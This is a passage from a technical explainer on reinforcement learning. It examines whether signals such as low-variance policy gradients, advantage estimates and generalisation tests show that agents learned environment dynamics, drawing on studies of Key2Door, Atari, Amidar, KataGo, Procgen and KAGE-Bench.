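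The pattern of smoothness matters more than the amount, because a good critic's estimates depend on what a state leads to, not on how it looks. If the estimate fell from 0.99 to 0.68 when we removed the key at location 6, that would be strong evidence that the critic had learned the key's value there, because the change in appearance alone would not produce a drop that large.

Errors along a path are more informative when we measure them on transitions that the critic hasn't trained on, but the choice of transition matters. Suppose we put the Key2Door agent at location 6 without the key and have it step left. The critic that uses only the location has an error of about −0.04, the same as with the key. Moving the agent back and forth between locations 3 and 6 would never reveal the mistake, but having it step through the door without the key gives an error of nearly −1.

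A critic that passes the test at the door has learned that the key matters to the reward, but it may not have learned where each move leads, as the example of the fork with the red and blue rooms showed.

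## What low-variance improvement signals show

The third apparent sign of learned dynamics is an improvement signal that varies little between samples. To judge it, we need to know how the signal arises and what else could reduce its variance.

### From sampled returns to a gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy network's weights, $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average total reward, leaving discounting aside for now. Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the average fastest. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so:

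$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla p(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)\bigr]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting-state probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the weights:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

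The transition function no longer appears in this gradient, so an agent can estimate the gradient by playing episodes and averaging, without estimating the dynamics. This method is called REINFORCE.

Rewards that came before an action can't depend on it, so we can replace $R(\tau)$ with $G_t$, the total from step $t$ onwards. We can also subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, which may depend on the state but not on the action:

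$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because its average contribution in every state is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline can change the variance a great deal. Suppose the Key2Door agent is at location 6 with the key, tosses a coin to choose this one move, and goes right from then on. Going right on this move gives a return of 1, and going left gives 0.96. A single weight sets the probability of going right through the logistic function, so with even odds $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. Each sample of the gradient is this number times the difference between the return and the baseline.

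| Baseline | Sample after going right | Sample after going left | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the noise is 49 times as large as the signal. Subtracting the average value of the two moves, 0.98, removes all of the noise, even though this average contains no information about where either move leads.

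### Estimating the advantage

With the state's value as the baseline, the signal is an estimate of the advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The advantage is positive for actions better than the policy's average in a given state and negative for worse ones. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that using the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance in the policy gradient estimate.

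An agent has to estimate it from the critic. The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is one estimate. If the critic is exactly right, the average of $\delta_t$ over the possible next states equals the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation adds up later errors too, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisy, but errors in the critic don't bias the gradient. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first error remains, which usually has much lower variance, but a wrong critic biases the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because collecting more data does not remove it.

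Advantage estimates can have no variance and still fail to distinguish good moves from bad ones. As an extreme example, suppose the critic assigns 0.5 to every state in Key2Door and $\lambda$ is 0. Every move that doesn't reach the door then has an estimated advantage of $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.015$, in either direction, with or without the key.

Useful low-variance estimates don't require an explicit model. Schulman and colleagues used their entirely model-free algorithm to train simulated two-legged bodies to run and to get up from the ground.

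### What else steadies the signal

At least four things lower the variance:

- **A deterministic environment.** The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- **A settled policy.** The agent keeps meeting the same situations and choosing the same actions, so its returns differ less.
- **A good critic.** Its estimates account for most of the differences between returns. A critic that has memorised its training levels can do this too.
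- **Larger batches.** Averaging over $B$ independent trajectories divides the variance of the gradient estimate by $B$.

Only the critic's accuracy depends on what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the variance of the gradient into parts due to the state, the action and the rest of the trajectory. In a deterministic environment, the last two parts are zero if the policy always picks the same action in a given state, whatever the agent has learned.

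Large batches can also contain less information than their size suggests. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) points out that the states in one stretch of PPO's experience are very similar, and reports that training on only some of the transitions gave the same final performance. In Key2Door, the 128 steps that Suau's PPO agents collected at a time would hold about 18 copies of the best seven-move episode.

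A settled policy can make returns more alike without making the gradient less noisy. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied policies that sample a continuous action, such as a motor force, from a bell curve around a preferred value. As the curve narrows, $\nabla \log \pi$ becomes more sensitive to small deviations from that value. For a one-step linear system, the noise-to-signal ratio grows in proportion to $\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2$ when $\sigma$, the width of the bell curve, is much smaller than $\sigma_0$, the spread of the starting states.

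In their examples, the ratio typically rose as the policy approached an optimum, partly because the true gradient shrinks there. These results are for REINFORCE without a baseline, but they mean that an excellent policy can have a very noisy gradient. Noise is therefore poor evidence that an agent has failed to learn the dynamics.

### When nothing varies

If an agent in the ordinary Key2Door corridor always replays the same moves, one step left and then six steps right, every episode gives the same returns, because the environment is deterministic and every episode starts at location 2. A critic that has stored these returns makes no temporal-difference errors, so the estimated advantage and its variance are both 0 for every $\lambda$.

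This agent's improvement signal is as steady as possible, yet the agent has learned no dynamics. Its policy is a fixed list of actions that ignores the state, and its critic is a record of one episode.

The list doesn't have to be a good one. An agent that always walks straight to the door without the key gets a return of about −0.04 in every episode. Once a critic has stored those returns, the agent's advantages are also zero, so training doesn't push the agent in the other direction.

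The same thing happens in current language-model training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, the division is undefined, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient is then zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) adds that, when answers score either 0 or 1, this happens exactly when all of them are right or all of them are wrong, so a zero signal can't distinguish complete success from complete failure.

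### Skill and luck

A noisy signal can also come from the environment alone. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck*, separate the two sources by treating chance as the choices of an imaginary second agent, which they call nature. After the agent acts, nature picks the next state with the probabilities in the transition function. Nature's advantage is how much better the chosen next state is than the average one:

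$$B_\pi(s,a,s') = V_\pi(s') - \sum_{u} T(u \mid s,a)\,V_\pi(u)$$

The return then splits exactly into an average, a part due to the agent's actions (skill) and a part due to nature's (luck):

$$G = V_\pi(s_0) + \underbrace{\sum_{t} \gamma^t A_t}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t} \gamma^{t+1} B_t}_{\text{luck}}$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the agent's and nature's advantages at step $t$.

In a deterministic environment, luck is always zero. In the slippery version of Key2Door, half of all moves fail. If an agent that always walks right is at location 5 with the key, a successful step leads to a value of 0.98 and a slip leaves it at 0.94, so the luck is +0.02 or −0.02. The advantage of walking right is 0 because the policy never does anything else. All the variation in this agent's returns is therefore luck, and knowing how the floor behaves would not remove it from the observed rewards.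 An agent with a perfect model of the slippery floor would have a noisier signal than an agent that replays a list of actions in the ordinary corridor.

Separating luck from skill requires the dynamics, because nature's advantages must average to zero over the possible next states, and that average uses the transition probabilities. Pan and Schölkopf therefore trained a separate network to model transitions and tested the method on five simplified Atari games. In the deterministic games, estimating luck made no difference. In the games with random events, agents did best when training corrected for both skill and luck, worse when it corrected only for skill, and worst when it corrected for neither.

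So one kind of low-variance signal is evidence of learned dynamics. But the dynamics are in a component that the designers added for that purpose, and an investigator can test its predictions directly. The policy itself need not contain any dynamics. Narrow experience can be a problem here too. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the three quantities have a unique solution if the data can include every possible transition. They note that less varied data are enough if only the states and actions that the policy covers are of interest. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) has since applied the method to full Atari games, using models of the dynamics that need less computation.

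### How good real gradient estimates are

So far we have assumed that successful agents have steady signals. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, using PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated bodies that learn to move. Standard implementations estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. The researchers froze the policy at several points in training, computed a nearly exact gradient from ten million pairs, and compared its direction with that of ordinary estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

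The ordinary estimates matched the true direction poorly, and sometimes the similarity was zero or negative. The match got worse on harder tasks and later in training. Repeated estimates from the same policy also disagreed. The agents still kept improving throughout, so steady improvement in reward doesn't imply a steady improvement signal, which has to be measured separately.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that, on a two-legged walking task, the critic fitted its own training targets well, including on new data, but its values differed from the actual returns by about 50%. The targets depend partly on the critic's earlier estimates, so a low training error is weak evidence of accuracy.

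When the researchers replaced the critic with a much more accurate value function, the variance fell considerably. The ordinary critic reduced it only slightly compared with no baseline, but agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. The slight reduction in variance seems too small to explain this difference, which suggests that baselines help in some other way.

There is another gap between a steady estimate and a correct one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe a gradient estimator by two numbers. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between its average and the true gradient, and its noise scale $\nu$ is its variance relative to the squared length of that average. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected similarity is roughly

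$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$ but can't raise the expected similarity above $c$. In an invented example, one estimator has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, and another has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 10{,}000$. With 100 trajectories, their expected similarities are 0.42 and 0.10, so the first is far better. With 100,000 trajectories, they are 0.60 and 0.95, and the first estimator gives nearly the same direction every time, 53 degrees from the correct one.

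Wei and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs comparing PPO with GRPO. PPO, whose critic lowers noise but can introduce bias, generally led with small batches, and GRPO often caught up with or overtook it with larger ones. In a pendulum task with 25-step episodes, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic at 256 trajectories per batch. In a harder running task with 200-step episodes, the PPO versions that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 trajectories per batch.

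### Equal variance, different results

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether baselines do more than reduce variance. Their simplest environments are bandits, in which the agent has no states to distinguish and only chooses among a few levers, called arms. The variance of the gradient is lowest at one baseline and rises equally on either side, so two baselines equally far above and below it give the same variance.

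They tried this on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that favoured the worst arm. With the lower baseline, policies settled quickly, but some settled on the arm worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm, though this could take longer.

The cause is the sign of the reward minus the baseline. If the baseline is below 0.7, choosing the second-best arm gives a positive signal, which makes the agent more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, every update raises the probability of the best arm. They proved that, on this bandit, the baseline with the lowest variance can lead an agent to settle permanently on the wrong arm, while a baseline with higher variance leads it to the best arm with probability 1.

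Both results concern the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. This rescaling can reverse the trend in the variance. For example, with two arms worth 1 and 0 and the policy's value as the baseline, Chung and colleagues' formula shows the variance rising from about 7 to 97 as the probability of the good arm rises from 0.9 to 0.99. For the ordinary gradient, the variance falls from 0.058 to 0.0095. The policies are the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect anything the agent has learned.

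Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Agents with low baselines tended to get stuck on poor policies, and those with the lowest baseline ended up reaching no goal. This happened even though the researchers gave the agents the exact value of each sampled action, computed from the true dynamics.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) offers an explanation for why the usual value baseline helps. The baseline makes natural policy gradient updates less aggressive, and the paper proves that this is enough for the policy to converge to the best one, even though the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

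### Advantages and rare cases

Suau, who builds on this work, makes the strongest case for a link between the improvement signal and what an agent learns. He argues that training on advantages instead of raw action values makes an agent less likely to form a habit from policy confounding, the false correlation that its own policy creates.

Suppose the critic uses only a state representation $\Phi(s)$, such as the agent's location, while the action values come from actual returns and so reflect the full state. The critic's estimate is then an average over all the state-action pairs that share the representation, weighted by how often the policy produces them. Let $P$ be the share of one pair $(s,a)$, and let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average action value of all the others. Then:

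$$V(\Phi(s)) = P\,Q(s,a) + (1-P)\,\tilde{Q}$$

Subtracting this from $Q(s,a)$ gives Suau's theorem:

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = (1-P)\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr)$$

The factor $1-P$ is close to 0 for a pair that makes up nearly all of the agent's experience with that representation, and close to 1 for a rare one. Rare cases therefore affect each update more than common ones do.

Suau calculated the effect at location 6 of Key2Door for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities. The action value of stepping right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

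| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of right, with the key | Advantage of right, without the key | Advantage of left, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 | −0.657 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 | −0.608 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 | −0.456 |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 | −0.321 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 | −0.235 |

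Suppose the policy chooses the best action 90% of the time, and a batch contains no visit to location 6 without the key. With action values, each step right has a weight of 1 and strongly reinforces "at location 6, go right". With advantages, the weight is 0.006, about 170 times smaller, so the policy barely moves towards that rule. If the agent walks through the door without the key, the sample has no effect with action values, because its weight is 0. With advantages, its weight is −0.994, which strongly discourages the move.

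Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE agents on either advantages or action values in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, and averaged the results over ten runs. With both methods, agents trained on advantages did well in the training environments and in the altered versions that force the agent off its usual path. Agents trained on action values did poorly in the altered versions.

To see which variables the PPO policies used, he compared their action probabilities with and without the key at each location, after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. He measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Having the key or not made more difference to the policies trained on advantages than to those trained on action values. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on action values ended up largely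 ignoring the colour signal except at the start, while those trained on advantages used it throughout the maze.

#### Is it the weighting or the variance?

Advantages both lower the variance and change the weights, so these results alone don't show which change matters. The exact gradient is the same with either signal, so any difference must come from the samples.

Normalisation helps to separate the effect of the weights' size from that of their variance. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size before the update. In a batch containing only steps from location 6 with the key, under the 90% policy, this would raise a rightward step's weight from 0.006 to about 0.33. Dividing all the advantages by one number makes the update larger, but no less noisy relative to its size. Yet PPO agents did poorly in the altered Key2Door with normalised advantages and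 well without normalisation, which suggests that the size of the weights explains the difference, rather than the variance. Wei and colleagues have a related worry that in GRPO, dividing by a group's standard deviation can give too much weight to uninformative groups.

The results on batch size are less informative. Larger batches improved agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. Larger batches reduce the variance, but they are also more likely to include a visit without the key, and either effect could explain the improvement.

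The samples that best counter the habit increase the variance. If 999 advantages come from location 6 with the key, under the 90% policy, adding one step through the door without the key makes the variance more than five times as large. A very steady signal may therefore mean that the agent has stopped meeting the cases that would correct the habit.

The benefit may also be partly indirect. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on action values settled on one path for each colour, while those trained on advantages kept using a variety of paths. Because their location didn't reveal the colour, the agents trained on advantages still needed the signal. Less aggressive updates could have kept their behaviour varied, which could have prevented the habit even if the rare samples played no special role.

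Suau's analysis assumes discrete states and actions, and the theorem fails in its present form if a network that ignores the key also supplies the action values. He draws no conclusions about complex tasks from the three simple environments, and says that training on advantages doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the right variables.

An agent that does use them still needn't have learned the dynamics, since a general reactive rule would also pass the key-bit test.

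## Tests with unfamiliar states and changed rules

A memorised policy, a habit or a general reactive rule can produce all three signs of learned dynamics. To distinguish these from learned dynamics, an experimenter can test whether the agent copes with an unfamiliar situation. The meaning of the result depends on what the experimenter changed, because even an agent that has learned the dynamics perfectly should fail some of these tests.

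| What changes | Memorised policy | Habit | Learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| When actions take effect | A fixed list fails, but interpolation may cope | Works while the noise leaves the agent on its usual paths | Corrects the errors |
| The state, under the same rules | Fails away from the stored cases | Fails where the shortcut gives the wrong action | Predicts outcomes correctly |
| The level | Fails | Works if the shortcut also suits the new levels | Predicts outcomes correctly if the level contains familiar things |
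| Only the appearance | Fails if the picture no longer matches | Fails if the shortcut uses what changed | Copes if the agent can still tell what state it is in |
| The rules | Fails if the stored actions no longer work | Fails if the shortcut relied on the old rule | Is wrong about whatever changed until the agent updates its model |

The last column assumes that the agent acts on its predictions. An agent that follows a general reactive rule can often pass these tests too, so passing is usually stronger evidence against memorising than it is for having learned the dynamics.

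### Noise

Nearly all Atari games are deterministic in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most agents use to play them. Each game starts in the same state every time, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits the lack of randomness in the games it plays. It treats the whole history of actions and observations as its state and builds a tree of the histories it has encountered. It needs to try an action only once after a given history to record what follows. It works backwards from the ends of the tree to calculate the value of each action, then follows the best path so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

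The Brute technically has an explicit transition function, since every branch of its tree records what happened next. But it treats two histories that end in the same position as different states, so it can't apply what it learns on one path to another. It can predict only the transitions it has stored from its own past games.

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to expose such programs. At each time step, the environment has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play.

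| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's largest loss was 11%. However, the DQN agents in the last column had also trained with sticky actions. The table therefore compares learning methods and doesn't show how an agent trained without noise would perform once noise was added.

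*Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for such experiments, reports that the noise from sticky actions typically lowered the scores of two ordinary agents, DQN and its more elaborate successor Rainbow. Both still learned, and Rainbow still outscored DQN.

Varying only the start of the game is a weaker test. Some researchers made the agent wait for a random number of steps, or started it from positions reached in human games. Machado and colleagues point out that everything after the start remains deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the random wait has no effect.

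An agent that copes with sticky actions can't be replaying a fixed list of moves, but it may still have memorised a great deal. The maze agent with the "soft" lookup table collected its full reward under the same kind of noise. A habit also still works if the noise rarely moves the agent off its usual paths, as in Key2Door.

### Edited positions in Amidar

A more direct test is to choose the unfamiliar states deliberately. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) does this with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and scores the first time it crosses each one. Five enemies patrol the grid on a fixed timetable, and touching one ends the game.

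The researchers call good performance in on-policy states "repetition" and good performance in off-policy states "interpolation". They add a third group, unreachable states, which are valid states that no play from the start can reach. They call good performance in these states "extrapolation".

Good performance has two parts. The agent's value estimate $\hat v(s)$ must be close to the return $v_\pi(s)$ that it goes on to earn on average, and that return must be close to the best possible one, $v^*(s)$:

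$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

Here $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small tolerances. In off-policy and unreachable states, the same conditions apply to the value of every action.

Unreachable states have a practical advantage for testing because the agent can't have encountered them while exploring. With other off-policy states, an outside investigator often can't know which ones the agent encountered.

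Tests with unfamiliar states can also separate a general reactive rule from learned dynamics. In Suau's version of Key2Door, an agent can't reach location 0 without the key, because it picks up the key when it passes through location 1. The rule "go left without the key and right with it" therefore gives the best action in every state the agent can reach. If a test starts the agent at location 0 without the key, the rule sends it the wrong way. An agent that planned with the learned dynamics would step right, collect the key and continue to the door.

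#### The tests

Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar so that they could edit it. They trained a DQN agent with several standard improvements and then placed it in off-policy states in three ways:

- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. The agent took over 75 of these games at nine different points, from 100 to 900 steps in.
- **Agent swaps.** The agent took over partway through a game from an agent with a different network or training.
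- **Random actions.** The agent played normally for a while, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then resumed its policy.

To create unreachable states, they edited the game before play began. They removed between one and four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player somewhere else. Adding a segment counts as a rule change instead if we don't treat the board's layout as part of the state.

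#### The results

In one example, the researchers marked a single segment as crossed. This left the agent with slightly less to do, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Across all the tests, the agent did worst when segments were already crossed and when it started in a new place. In both cases it mostly stood still and often ended the game without crossing any segments.

When the agent began from the normal start, its value estimates were sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low. In off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high, and the overestimates were largest in the conditions where the agent earned the least reward. The estimates therefore did not indicate when the agent was performing poorly.

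Marking a segment as crossed doesn't change where moves lead or how the enemies travel. A memorised policy could easily fail after this edit, but an agent that had learned these dynamics and used them to choose its moves should have kept playing well.

The normal agent's failure with fewer enemies is weak evidence about what it had learned from the normal game, because the training method evidently worked poorly on that version. The researchers trained separate agents on each edited version of the game. These agents earned 94% of the normal agent's score with an added segment, 90% with random starting places, 77% with segments already crossed and 74% with a moved enemy, but only 14% with fewer enemies.

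Witty and colleagues also recorded the activity in the network's last layer and used it to measure how far each test state was from the training states. The agent did worse in more distant states, and the tests with crossed segments and new starting places were among the most distant. The network seems not to have mapped these states to similar ones from training. If it instead failed to distinguish states that differ, as with a representation of Key2Door that leaves out the key, the distance would be small.

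The most effective remedy was to vary the training by beginning every episode with 50 random actions. An agent trained this way earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent from human starts and in all the edited games. It did better in every condition, and with a moved enemy it came close to the agent trained for that change. Halving the fully connected layers also helped, but training until the ordinary score stopped rising made the agent slightly worse in unfamiliar states.

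Training with random openings may not have taught the network more about how the game works. The researchers froze the layers that process the picture and retrained the rest for 25 million steps against enemies that followed a different movement rule. The agents that had trained with random openings did not show a matching advantage in this test.

Amidar is only one game, and all these agents used one family of methods. The edits show that a skilled agent can lack basic flexibility, but they don't show how common this is.

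### Positions that an opponent looks for

In Go, an opponent can be trained to search for positions that a policy handles badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect in time, and then capture the whole ring. Strong human players learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

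In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but freshly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of the same attack.

KataGo has the dynamics, because its search applies the exact rules of Go. As with Leela's inconsistent ratings in chess, the fault more likely lies in the network that evaluates positions. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, and a strong player would have little reason to create these rings. An evaluation that works only on the usual kinds of position would fail on them.

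### New levels

An experimenter can also keep a game's rules and generate new levels. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares a network with three convolutional layers and a deeper network, each after 256 million steps. The table shows the percentage of CoinRun levels each network solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
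|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a generalisation gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000, the gap was 2 points for the deeper network and 12 for the small one. The number of training levels is therefore not enough to predict how well an agent will generalise.

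In a harder variant with several coins and larger levels, training scores fell and then rose as the number of training levels increased. Agents averaged 14.0 on their training levels when there were 100 of them, 10.4 when there were 1,600, and 16.0 when the supply was unlimited. On new levels, they averaged 2.2, 8.9 and 15.9. The paper attributes the later rise in training scores to skills that work across many levels. Training scores may dip when there are too many levels to memorise but too few to teach those skills well.

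*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 Procgen games, training PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on few levels overfit strongly in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the way agents usually train on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level after finishing one. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, which they call "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

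All levels of a game share the same rules of movement. An agent that had learned how far it jumps, and used this to time its jumps, should have kept at least part of its skill on a new level. Near-total failure therefore suggests that the agent had memorised actions or outcomes.

Moderate success on new levels is weak evidence that an agent has learned the dynamics. To find out which scores are trivial, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see the screen. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, these averaged 5 out of a possible 10. That version differs from the one in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent that solves 67% of new levels may be doing only slightly better than one that can't see the screen. Even a near-perfect score could come from a reactive rule such as "run right and jump at obstacles".

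### Simplified games

New levels can be harder than old ones, which gives an agent an excuse for failing. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on simplified versions of games they had mastered. They edited the memory of Atari games during play and produced more than 224 variations of over 33 games. For example:

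- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still.
- In Kangaroo, the dangerous monkeys and coconuts are gone.
- In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks line up and stop moving.
- In Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent.

The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, so they had learned to cope with noise. Most of them still did far worse on one variation of each of 15 games than on the originals. IMPALA, which has a larger network than the other pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its score above random play in 10 of these games, and the other methods did worse. Averaged over a larger set of variations, IMPALA still scored above the human expert level.

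About 130 people also played one game each. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played the variation for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars chased the player constantly, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

These results show that most of the variations are not too hard for people, but they don't give a reliable comparison of what people and agents had learned beforehand. The people played the variation last, so they had more practice, and they could keep learning as they played, while the agents' policies were fixed during the test.

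In the original game of Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers found that agents use the paddle's position to decide how to return the ball. Images of what influenced the agents' choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agents were tracking the ball. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they hid the opponent or changed its behaviour.

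The opponent's paddle follows the ball whatever the agent does, so this shortcut doesn't come from the agent's own habits. An accurate model of ordinary Pong would include the correlation between paddle and ball. The failure shows that the policy relied on the paddle, but an agent could have learned the original dynamics well and still settled on such a policy.

### Changes in appearance

A variation may change both how the game looks and how it works. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game whose graphics they could change without changing the dynamics or rewards, so that they could measure the effect of appearance alone.

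They also proved what any drop in score must come from. Let $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ produces picture $o$ under graphics settings $\xi$. An agent without memory, which chooses actions from pictures alone, then behaves as if it followed this policy over the underlying states:

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

It earns the same return as an agent that sees the states and follows $\pi_\xi$. Any difference in score between two settings must come entirely from the actions the agent chooses in the same underlying states.

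The researchers trained PPO agents under 34 pairs of settings, with ten runs for each. The table averages the results by type of change.

| What changed | Success with the training graphics | Success with the new graphics | Loss of distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
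| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |

The success rates exaggerate some of these losses, because an agent succeeds only if it covers 490 units of a course where the best runs cover about 500. After the layout's colour changed, agents still travelled almost as far on average, but many no longer reached 490 units.

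A policy that always holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds in 59% of episodes, although the penalties for jumping give it a very low return. After most changes to the filter or lighting, the unfamiliar images led trained agents to choose such poor actions that they succeeded much less often than this policy, which ignores the screen.

As in Amidar, variety in training made a large difference. Agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success when the background was purple, lime or indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19%.

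None of these failures shows that an agent lacked knowledge of the dynamics, because the dynamics stayed the same and the policy might have misidentified what was in the image. The proof doesn't settle this either, because a network that can't detect the edge of a red platform and a policy with a shortcut tied to the colour cyan would both choose different actions after the change.

### Changed physics

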